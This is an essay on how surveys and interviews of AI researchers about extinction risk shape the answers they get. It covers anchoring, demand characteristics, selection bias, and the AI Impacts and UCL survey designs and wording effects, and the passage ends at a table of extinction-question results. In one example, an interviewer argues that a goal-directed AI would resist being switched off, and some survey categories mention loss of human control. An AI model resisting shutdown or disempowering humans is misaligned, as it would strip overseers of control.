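# When asking experts about AI risk changes what they believe

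## How a question can change an answer, a belief or an action

In surveys and interviews about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers ask people who build, study or forecast AI how likely it is to cause serious harm, including human extinction, and when they expect systems that could do so. AI Impacts, a research organisation, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series of surveys of AI researchers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters (people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate) tried to persuade one another. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, is a repeated survey of one group of experts.

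Forecasters want experts' probability estimates because nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past frequencies. Governments, funders and companies want them for planning, since how much to spend on a danger depends partly on how probable it is. Advocates want them because a figure backed by a profession persuades people, and some interviewers hope the conversation will draw the expert into safety work. A single study can serve both forecasters, who would like to leave the expert's opinion unchanged, and advocates, who would like to change it.

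Elicitation means getting people to state their beliefs, often as probabilities or dates, by a set procedure. In the statistician's version, set out in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), the result is a subjective probability distribution, meaning a range of possible values for an uncertain quantity, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each one is. For a yes-or-no event such as extinction by 2100, the distribution reduces to one number, which is a degree of confidence. Someone who says 5% finds the event about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty. Phillips (1970), in *The ‘true probability’ problem*, urged scientists to drop the idea of a "true" probability. On this account, a person has a feeling of uncertainty and translates it into a number, and outside influences can affect the feeling, the translation, or both.

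Much of the confusion about surveys of experts comes from failing to distinguish a question's effects on answers, beliefs and actions. Reactivity is any change in a person's belief or behaviour caused by being asked about it. A response effect is a change in the answer caused by how the question is asked, and it need not reflect any change in belief.

### Five histories of one number

Ruth is a hypothetical researcher who trains speech-recognition models at a university. Someone asks her for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and her recorded answer is 5%.

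Perhaps Ruth has thought for years that the chance is about 1%. She writes 5% on a questionnaire that includes a sample answer of 20%, though she would have told a colleague 1% over lunch the same day. This is a response effect, and it is called anchoring when the cause is a number or example the respondent has just seen. A framing effect is a difference in answers between wordings that seem equivalent. Survey designers can detect these effects with a split-sample experiment, in which they assign respondents at random to different versions of a question. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a well-known example from the Cold War. When interviewers asked Americans whether to admit communist reporters to the United States, 37% said yes. In the other half of the sample, interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, and 73% said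 yes to admitting communist reporters. The experiment shows that the order of the questions changed the answers, but it cannot show that anybody already held a settled view on Soviet journalists.

Ruth may have had no settled view either. In that case she reads the question, remembers a film, a colleague's worry about engineered viruses and her own trouble getting a model to transcribe Glaswegian, and arrives at 5%. *Belief Assessment*, a paper on how decision analysts question experts, separates forming a belief from assessing a probability that qualifies it. Anchoring can distort the assessment without changing the belief. Here the question also prompted Ruth to form the belief, so 5% is an honest report of an opinion she formed a few seconds earlier.

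Or suppose Ruth privately thinks the chance is one in a thousand, but the invitation came from an institute for the prevention of global catastrophes, and she gathers that such a small number would look flippant. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) used the term demand characteristics for all the cues that convey an experimenter's hypothesis to the subject, including campus rumour, the original request to take part, the experimenter and the laboratory. More generally, demand characteristics are cues from which respondents can infer which answer the asker hopes for or expects.

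Orne came to the idea while looking for tasks so tedious that people would refuse them, to test whether hypnosis gives more control over a person than an ordinary experiment does. Subjects received some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, and were told to keep working. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the subjects did. In another version, subjects had to tear every finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, and they still went on for hours. Afterwards they said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. These were informal pilots with three or four people to a group. Orne thought that volunteers want the study to succeed and want to be a "good subject", so they work out its purpose and help achieve it.

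Two of Orne's observations make Ruth's case harder to interpret. Subjects mostly followed the cues without consciously complying, so she may well mean the 5% when she writes it. When the cues became too obvious, people tended to lean the other way in an effort to be honest, so if Ruth finds the institute alarmist, she might write zero. Orne thought no experiment could be free of such cues, though researchers can set bounds on how much they change an answer.

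An interviewer can also simply persuade an expert. Ruth starts at 1%. The interviewer asks whether she has considered that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. She hasn't, and after half an hour of discussion she ends at 5%, a figure she would now defend to anyone. Her belief has changed, and she can say why. Zaller and Feldman also describe "persuasion by framing", in which a speaker supplies nothing new and only brings some of the listener's existing thoughts to the front. A reader can rarely tell from a transcript which of these happened. Comparing an expert's answers before and after the interview doesn't isolate the effect of the argument either. As Orne remarked, when an experimenter gives the same test twice with something in between, even the dullest student knows that a change is expected.

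In the remaining case, the question changes what Ruth does but not her answer. She has put the probability of extinction at 5% for years, and she writes 5%. But because she was asked, she spends the weekend reading about AI safety, and in the spring she moves a doctoral student on to the subject. A question-behaviour effect is a change in what people later do, caused by having asked them about it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests and found a small average effect. The questions were mostly about people's own intentions or predictions, on matters such as vaccination, shopping and blood donation. The paper found little support for the usual explanations, such as that the question brings an existing attitude to mind or makes people uneasy about the gap between their conduct and their standards.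 These questions are fairly similar to asking Ruth whether she intends to work on safety, but not to asking her for the probability of extinction, so applying the result to that question is a guess.

McCambridge (2015), in *From question-behaviour effects in trials to the social psychology of research participation*, argued that even a small effect can matter in health trials, because it can bias the estimate of how well a treatment works. Repeated surveys have a similar problem, called panel conditioning, in which earlier rounds change the answers that people give in later ones. If Ruth's weekend of reading takes her to 8% by next year, the organisers will record a rise in expert concern that their own survey prompted.

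Asking Ruth again a month later, in neutral words and without naming any organization, would help distinguish some of these explanations. Her answer would drop back to 1% if an anchor had raised it, or to 0.1% if the institute's name had. It would stay near 5% if the interviewer had convinced her. If she had made the number up on the spot, she might give almost any answer.

### Was there a belief before the question?

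Many people may have no belief on many subjects before they are asked, so we can't assume that Ruth had an earlier belief for the questions to distort. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used interviews in which the same American voters answered the same policy questions about two years apart. Only about 13 in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed a coin.

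People's first-round answers predicted their third-round answers as well as their second-round answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second-round answers should have been the better predictor. Converse explained the result with a "black and white" model, in which a hard core holds perfectly stable opinions and everyone else answers at random each time. The model fitted the data almost exactly on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. It fitted other issues less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who really were changing their minds. Converse concluded that large portions of the electorate "do not have meaningful beliefs" even about long-running political disputes. Researchers call answers given without such beliefs non-attitudes.

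Zaller and Feldman agreed that people's answers are unstable but rejected the idea that they are random, like coin flips. One of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Both answers expressed real opinions. Zaller and Feldman's model has three axioms. Most people hold reasons for favouring each side of most issues, which the model calls considerations. They answer by averaging whichever considerations are salient at that moment. Which considerations come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to think of those they have thought about recently. A preceding question, the interviewer's identity or last night's news can therefore bring particular considerations to mind.

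If four in five of a voter's considerations point the same way, and the voter answers each time from whichever one comes to mind, two interviews will produce the same answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, however long the gap between them. That is close to Converse's thirteen in twenty, so a public in which everyone leans one way but nobody has a fixed answer could produce results much like his.

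To test the model, Zaller and Feldman had interviewers ask people in 1987 what went through their minds on three policy questions, and again a month later. Among those who commented just after answering, people whose remarks over both interviews all favored one side repeated their answer about nine times in ten. People with evenly balanced remarks did so between five and six times in ten, though there were only seven to eleven of them per question. Consistency within a single interview barely predicted whether people would repeat their answer, which suggests that people often do not notice their own conflict while they are answering. An expert could therefore sound certain, give five reasons on the same side and still answer differently a month later.

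The same thing happens with money at stake. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Slovic reviewed experiments in which people contradicted themselves when the method of asking changed. In a Las Vegas casino, researchers offered gamblers two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Players chose each about equally often, but when they had to name a selling price, they priced the second bet higher 88% of the time. Among players who had just chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second higher. Economists who set out to discredit the finding reproduced it. It disappeared only in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, all of which extinction forecasts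 lack.

Slovic thought that people often construct their preferences, and their beliefs too, while they are being asked about them. The evidence is mainly about preferences, whereas Ruth's 5% is a claim about the future. A preference constructed in an interview has no outside standard to meet, but a forecast constructed there may still turn out well if the thoughts that went into it were good. Such a forecast is still poor evidence of what Ruth believed last week.

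Most of this evidence concerns voters and gamblers, and experts may be less easily swayed because they have thought about their subject. Converse found that people who raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers about it. He also estimated that eighteen in twenty congressmen would take the same position after two years, though he inferred this from roll-call votes because no one had re-interviewed them. Zaller and Feldman agree that some people, such as political activists, hold wholly consistent sets of considerations, so changing the order of questions would have little effect on their answers.

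But caring about a subject does not by itself protect people from question-order effects. In one set of experiments that Zaller and Feldman cite, the people affected by question order were those who called the issue very important and also had mixed feelings about it. Their answers shifted by 19 percentage points on average. Training may not help either. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers about as much as it swayed other people. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), by the same researchers, also found framing effects, and a compulsory pause for reflection did not reduce them. Both papers tested moral judgments about hypothetical cases, which is a different task from forecasting.

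The expert's field probably matters more. Converse found that the public divides into many small "issue publics", each with real opinions on its own subject and few on neighbouring ones. Ruth knows a great deal about speech recognition, but her publications don't show whether she belongs to the issue public for human extinction. The objection is a good one for people who have worked on catastrophic risk and have stated a number before, but weak for the many AI researchers who first meet the question in the survey. Even in the first group, the stable opinion may be "unlikely, but worth worrying about" rather than 5%.

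### What a study can aim at

A survey may aim to record what experts thought before anyone asked them. This works only for respondents who already had a view, so the researcher has to identify them and keep arguments, example numbers and statements of purpose to a minimum. Everyone else's answers are first reactions to one particular wording. These can still be useful, since a journalist or minister who telephoned an expert would also get a first reaction.

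Another aim is to learn the expert's considered view, meaning what they would say after time, evidence and perhaps discussion with others. A researcher with this aim no longer tries to avoid influencing the answer. Slovic quotes colleagues who wanted the designers of such studies to work as architects who build a defensible judgement, not as archaeologists who uncover one. The result then depends on the materials, which somebody has to choose. More thought also does not reliably make answers more stable. Zaller and Feldman expected people who had to stop and think before answering to give steadier answers a month later. These people's answers were no steadier, and those of the less politically aware were less steady, though the two versions of the survey also handled "no opinion" differently, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

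A researcher can also study whether a given argument, wording or conversation raises or lowers people's estimates, and by roughly how much, without knowing anyone's real estimate. This suits the many respondents who lean one way but have no fixed number. It works best when each person answers once and the researcher randomly chooses who hears the argument before answering, because someone who gives a number before and after the argument can see what the researcher is looking for.

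## Inviting experts and deciding whether to name the risk

Most experts first hear of a study through an email from a stranger. They learn from it who is asking, roughly what the study is about and whether they will be paid, and most of them delete it. The organisers have to decide how much the email should reveal, and whether the questionnaire should name extinction or leave respondents to bring it up.

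A sponsor effect is a change in a survey's results caused by what people know or guess about who runs or pays for it. It can change the answers, as the institute's name did with Ruth's, and it can change who answers, if a colleague of hers sees the name and deletes the email. Selection by topic also changes who answers, because people who care about a subject are more willing to spend a quarter of an hour on it. An email announcing a survey on human extinction will attract people who worry about extinction, along with some who want to say that it is nonsense. Careful wording in the questionnaire can't fix this, because people who don't respond to the email never see the questionnaire.

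A self-selected group can give very different answers from a profession as a whole. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard answered a version of an ESPAI question on extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their mean answer before the event began was 50.5%, while the AI researchers who answered the original question in 2023 had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Selection probably explains a good part of that gap, but it is unclear how much, because the audience were not a sample of AI researchers, they chose from ranges instead of typing a number, their version of the question had an extra qualification, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

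### How AI Impacts recruited its respondents

For the 2023 ESPAI, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) listed people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, such as the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Nobody could volunteer for the list, which had about 21,800 names. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The emails gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

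They also tested whether to pay. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team put the addresses in random order, offered the first 1,003 people $50 and offered the next 1,003 nothing. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment helps against selection by topic because it gives people a reason to answer that has nothing to do with their opinion of AI. After at least four reminders, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, which is 15% of the 18,459 addresses that worked. (There is now a later round, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents, but the published arguments about recruitment mostly concern 2023.)

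A 15% response rate is ordinary for a mailing of this size, but it is a poor guide to bias, which depends on whether the other 85% think differently. Suppose that 40% of respondents put the chance of something like extinction at 10% or more, and that researchers with this view were three times as likely to reply as everyone else. Then the true share in the field would be about 18%. In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter judged a threefold difference implausibly large for an invitation that mentioned only progress in AI, but did not measure the difference.

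The invitation was vague, but it gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations (Oxford, Bonn and AI Impacts itself) and linked to earlier surveys. In a methodology *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, describes an informal test of sponsor effects. In 2022 she sent the survey out under different logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and also under no logo. Every combination drew replies from 8–9% of recipients. The listed affiliations made some difference, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford alone did especially well, and Oxford with its own Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the email and dropping versions that did poorly.

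Even a more careful test of response rates could miss a change in who responds, because a logo that attracts fifty worried researchers and puts off fifty sceptics leaves the rate unchanged. To find a sponsor effect on the results, researchers would have to assign the sponsor's name at random and compare the answers.

Grace and her co-authors used public details to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average recipient, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Some of these groups also answered differently. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the field. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median 10% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for Europeans and North Americans, so having too few of them would lower the overall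 result. The comparison covers only traits that researchers can look up, so it doesn't include what non-responders think about extinction.

The best evidence against selection by topic comes from the respondents who cared least. Grace and colleagues asked everyone how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning at most that it had come up in conversation a few times, gave extinction a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. People like that are unlikely to have opened the survey in order to sound an alarm. The ones who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. (One table in the paper shows a far wider gap, with 71% of the second group and 34% of the first putting more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome. It is hard to square with another of the paper's tables, where the median for that outcome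 among people who had thought more is 5%.)

Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, which Grace uses as a rough upper bound on the share of AI safety researchers in the sample. But about four in ten said they had thought about it enough to have their own views. It is unknown whether the same is true of people who did not respond to the email.

### The people who read the questions and left

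Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023. He read the questions and declined. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any set of answers could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption. He liked some of the questions, but wanted money to go to careful analysis of each risk, which he doubted respondents were doing.

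His objection is partly a complaint about the questions, which would stand even if everyone had answered. It also suggests that the survey may be missing sceptics who left when they saw what it was about. Grace estimates that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions, or roughly 490 people, left without answering any. Among those who stayed, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome "(e.g. human extinction)". If all 490 would have answered below 5%, that share would fall to 49%, and the median would fall to just under 5%.

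That worst case is unlikely. People could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many of those who left had probably not reached it. Of those who began answering, 95% got to the last question.

This is a good argument for a vague invitation. People like Dietterich will still refuse, but they will do so after opening the survey, so the organisers can count them and see which page they had reached. If the email itself names extinction, the organisers can't tell these people from the thousands who were too busy to respond. One busy non-respondent, Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally ignores requests for work from strangers, and guessed that the survey therefore leaned towards junior people. It did, though AI Impacts found that this made little difference.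 Among respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, close to the figure for everyone. Among those with twenty or more years in their field, 48.0% did. Mitchell also complained that the list left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Payments and reminders can't correct that omission, because they only reach people on the list.

A vague invitation can also cause problems. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because he thought the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Experts who feel tricked into lending their names to a headline may not answer the next round. An honest but general description in the invitation, followed by a fuller one on the opening page, would probably annoy fewer people, though it would also lose a few more.

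Critics also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, which funds work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), paid for the 2023 survey. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there was little reason to please anybody, and that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. This answers the suspicion that the organisers wanted a particular result, but respondents may still have thought they did.

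Recruitment matters just as much when reading newer polls. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 35% preferred slower progress. Three eventful years could easily explain the rise, but so could a different list of invitees, a more explicit invitation or the different question.

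### Asking researchers what worries them

A team at University College London (UCL) made the opposite choice and left it to respondents to mention extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether the public debate, with its extreme promises and threats, matched what researchers thought. Along with many closed questions, they asked an open one, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

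The team drew its list from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before publication. From 43,325 articles in four AI categories, posted between January 2020 and February 2024, they identified 165,226 authors and wrote to a random sample of 99,516. They sent two reminders and offered no payment. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. They analysed 4,260 responses, leaving out people who had not ticked the consent box. Just over three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, a quarter worked in the United States, and 95% said their job involved AI mostly or somewhat.

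The team first tried to sort the open answers with topic-modelling software, which groups texts automatically, but found it unhelpful. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and sorted all 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of this work, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

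No single worry dominated: malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 people, which the paper's abstract rounds to 3%.

The 3.4% depends on how the coders defined the category. They counted several related concerns separately: alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will act on human values and stay under human control (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent in the disempowerment category foresaw the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems grew more capable, which is close to what AI Impacts asked about. An answer could fall under several categories, so adding the percentages may count some people twice. The share who named at least one of these concerns is between 4%, if the categories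 overlap as much as possible, and 12%, if they don't overlap at all, so it is a minority either way. Karanam similarly warns that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

UCL's results also have selection problems. The invitation came from a university department that studies science and society, so people interested in the social side of technology may have been more likely to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection and warn against reading too much into the results.

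### What each team says about the other

O'Donovan and colleagues think the design of the ESPAI undermines its findings. They object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, when studies of earlier technologies suggest that those closest to a technology are the most uncertain about it. They point out that the organisation focuses on existential risk. They also argue that asking for probabilities hides the diversity of researchers' opinions and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

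Grace's *FAQ* (October 2025) answers several critics and discusses the UCL team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). She argues that UCL's method was weaker than her own. She puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for her survey, and complains that the team was not transparent enough about how it chose its population, excluded a fifth of the completed surveys and did not report efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias.

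UCL reports a response rate of 7.6% because it counts everyone who started the survey, while Grace divides the 4,260 analysed responses by all the invitations. Neither figure is quite comparable with her 15% for the ESPAI, which counts everyone who answered at least one question, but the ESPAI had a higher response rate on any count. The complaint about transparency does not fit the 2026 paper, which gives the article categories, the dates and the number of authors. The complaint about non-response mostly stands. The team sent reminders, but reported no comparison between people who replied and people who didn't.

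Grace agrees with more of the criticism than the tone of the exchange suggests. She says that experts' predictions are inconsistent and should count only as rough estimates. She defends asking for them because the answers disprove the old claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and because governments are relying on guesses about the future anyway. The ESPAI did ask about other kinds of risk. Half the respondents rated eleven concerns over the next thirty years, and 86% of these thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. But AI Impacts had chosen the eleven, so respondents whose main worry was hype or the public's misunderstanding of AI could not rate it. Both worries appeared in more than 5% of UCL's open answers.

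### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

UCL's 3% is the share of respondents who named existential risk as their biggest worry, while AI Impacts' 5% is the median probability that respondents gave for extinction. Suppose every expert is almost certain that AI will make fake news worse, and puts extinction at 5%. If they all named fake news as their biggest worry, UCL would report 0% for existential risk and AI Impacts 5%. If every expert instead gave extinction a 1 in 200 chance but worried about it most because the loss would be so great, UCL would report 100% and AI Impacts 0.5%. Neither figure can therefore be calculated from the other.

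UCL's data contain the same kind of gap on subjects unrelated to extinction. Besides the open question, the team gave respondents a list of possible harms and let them select as many as they liked. Tech Brew (2025) reported the totals, which were very different from the open answers.

| Harm on the list | Selected it | Nearest category of open answer | Wrote it unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and fake news | 77% | Misinformation | 8.8% |
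| Personal data used without consent | 65% | Privacy | 4.0% |
| More cybercrime | 59% | Fraud; security | 0.9%; 1.2% |

Part of the difference arises because the open question allowed only one worry. It would be badly wrong to conclude from the open answers that nine in ten researchers are relaxed about misinformation, and it is just as unsafe to conclude from the 3.4% figure that nearly all researchers think the risk of extinction is negligible. Where the two teams asked about similar things, their respondents gave similar answers. In UCL's survey, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse. In the ESPAI, 68.3% thought good outcomes from machines that surpass people were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

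People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, as Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers predicts, and what comes to mind depends on what they have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Some of UCL's respondents may have considered extinction and dismissed it, while others may never have considered it, and the 3.4% includes neither group.

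A weakness of asking for the probability of extinction is that everyone who answers has to consider it, even if they never had before. In the ESPAI, respondents who had hardly thought about the subject still gave a median of 5%, which is good evidence that alarmed volunteers did not produce the survey's result. But these respondents are also the most likely to have made up their number on the spot.

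Researchers should choose between an open question and one that names the risk according to what they need to know. An open question is better for finding out what the profession talks about, what it would like regulators to do first, or which harms the organisers have overlooked. It is poor at detecting unlikely disasters, because people asked for their biggest worry tend to name something familiar that is already happening. The answers can also be too vague to use. Karanam found that few of the many people who worried about misuse described any particular use. A question that names the risk is better for planners who must weigh a small chance of a very large loss, because they need a probability from people who would not have raised the subject themselves. They also need to know how much the wording changes that probability, which is why AI Impacts asked the extinction question in three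 versions, with medians of 5% or 10%.

### Asking both, with the open question first

A single survey can include both an open question about worries and a question about the probability of human extinction, but the order matters. Once respondents have read the words "human extinction", nobody can tell whether they would have thought of it themselves. An open question doesn't name a particular worry, so it affects the later probability estimates much less. Mentioning catastrophe in the invitation or on the consent page creates the same problem, as does listing everyday harms before the open question. O'Donovan and colleagues don't say whether their list came before their open question. If it did, it may have prompted some of the answers about misinformation.

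In an online survey, the open question should have its own page, and respondents should not be able to change their answer after seeing later questions. The open question will still have some influence on later answers, because someone who has just written about deepfakes will have them in mind when asked about extinction. The organisers can measure this effect by asking a randomly chosen minority the probability question first. That will influence the minority's open answers, but the organisers will learn how far the open question shifts everyone else's probabilities.

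Asking the same people both questions also shows which of them mentioned extinction before anyone named it and what probability they later gave, which surveys of different people cannot do. If AI researchers resemble Converse's voters, those who mentioned it unprompted are the most likely to have had an opinion already, so their probabilities are worth reporting separately.

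## Wording questions about dates, scenarios and extinction

The wording of survey questions can distort experts' answers. Questions that look like paraphrases of each other can draw answers decades apart. Grace says that earlier rounds of the ESPAI showed this, so the organisers have since kept every version of the questions and given each one to a random subset of respondents. The 2023 survey is therefore also a set of split-sample experiments, in which any difference between versions too large to be chance must come from the questions.

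The 2023 results appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. Grace ran another round in 2024 with almost the same questions, but most of the arguments about wording and recruitment concern the 2023 round.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues asked when AI would reach high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider whether machines could do this, not whether anyone would use them for it.

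Half of the respondents got a fixed-probabilities question, which asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got a fixed-years question, which asked for the probability by dates 10, 20 and 40 years away. For every other milestone, the last date was 50 years away. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, and the team kept it so that the rounds would match. Each person had the same format throughout the survey.

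Respondents give points on the same curve in both formats. If Ruth thinks there is an even chance of such machines within 20 years, she should write "20 years" next to 50% in one format and "50%" next to 20 years in the other. But respondents who filled in years put the 50% chance at 17 years, and those who filled in probabilities put it at 34. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

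Nobody knows which format is more accurate. Both contain hints, which may push answers in opposite directions. A fixed-probabilities question asks when the chance will reach 90%, which suggests that it will. Respondents could write "never", and some did, but that takes some confidence. A fixed-years question asks how likely the event is by certain dates, so a sceptic can write 2%, 5% and 10% without rejecting the question's premise.

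Some of the gap may also come from the analysis. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. People answering a fixed-probabilities question state their 50% date, but if someone gives 5%, 15% and 30% for the three dates in a fixed-years question, their 50% date depends on how the fitted curve continues after the last answer.

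Some respondents misunderstood the task. About one in thirteen gave at least one set of answers in which the probability fell over time, such as 60% within ten years and 30% within twenty. This is impossible because anything that happens within ten years also happens within twenty. Some of these people also gave sets of probabilities that added up to 100%, so they were probably dividing 100% among the three dates. The team removed these answers, but it could not detect people who had misunderstood the question and happened to give rising numbers.

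Grace and colleagues weighted the two question formats equally and estimated a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2047. A reader who sees only this date would not know that answers to the two formats differed by 17 years.

### All tasks or all occupations

Another part of the survey asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, again meaning that unaided machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave an even chance by 2116, 69 years later than for every task. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The two groups' dates for a 10% chance were much closer, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

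An occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. If so, the two groups were predicting the date of the same event, and their answers can't both be right. Connacher Murphy, who works on LEAP and took part in a forum discussion of survey wording, thinks people can reasonably dispute that tasks and occupations are equivalent. A job also involves deciding which tasks need doing and taking responsibility for the result, but "every task" presumably includes those, and it is hard to believe that they would take machines another seven decades.

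Grace and colleagues offered several other explanations in the 2024 preprint of their paper. In tests of the questions, some people seemed to think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". A respondent who pictured tasks on a screen would naturally give an earlier date.

Some people may also have read the occupations question as asking when machines would actually replace workers, which depends on laws, unions and costs, even though it told them to think about feasibility. But the same respondents thought machines would be able to replace truck drivers and shop assistants by about the late 2030s. That is early for anyone who was waiting for whole industries to adopt the machines, so it counts against this misreading as the main cause. The misreading could still have affected answers about jobs such as surgery, where people expect more resistance.

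Only respondents to the tasks question were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Those asked about occupations could lower their estimates to allow for a war or a ban on AI research. The occupations group gave automation a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116, so its figure for 2047 was in between, perhaps 20%. The tasks group gave 50% for 2047. For disruption alone to explain this gap, respondents would have to think a major disruption 60% likely, even if it always prevented automation by 2047, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

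The preceding questions are a more promising explanation. Before the occupations group reached the question about all jobs, it gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then had to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and give a date for that too. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). People who have just given a date for the job they think is hardest to automate cannot sensibly give an earlier date for all jobs. The tasks group was not asked to think of the hardest task.

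If this is the cause, the later date may be the more carefully considered one, because the sequence of questions influenced the answer by drawing attention to something relevant. A researcher would leave the sequence out to get first impressions, or add a similar one to the tasks question to get considered forecasts.

The survey can't show which explanation is right, because the two sets of questions differ in several ways at once. Random assignment shows only that the sets as a whole produce different answers. To find the cause, the organisers would have to vary one feature at a time. For example, they could ask half of the tasks group to name the hardest task first and see how much the 69-year gap shrinks.

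The survey also produced a third estimate without asking for a date. The team asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered since they started. If someone has worked in an area for five years and thinks it has come a fifth of the way, the area would need another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This weakly supports the earlier date. Each projection covers only one area of AI, and the last area to reach human level will take longer than the typical one. On the other hand, the projections ignore acceleration, which 60% of respondents thought they had seen during their careers.

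### Three wordings for extinction

The survey randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
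| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

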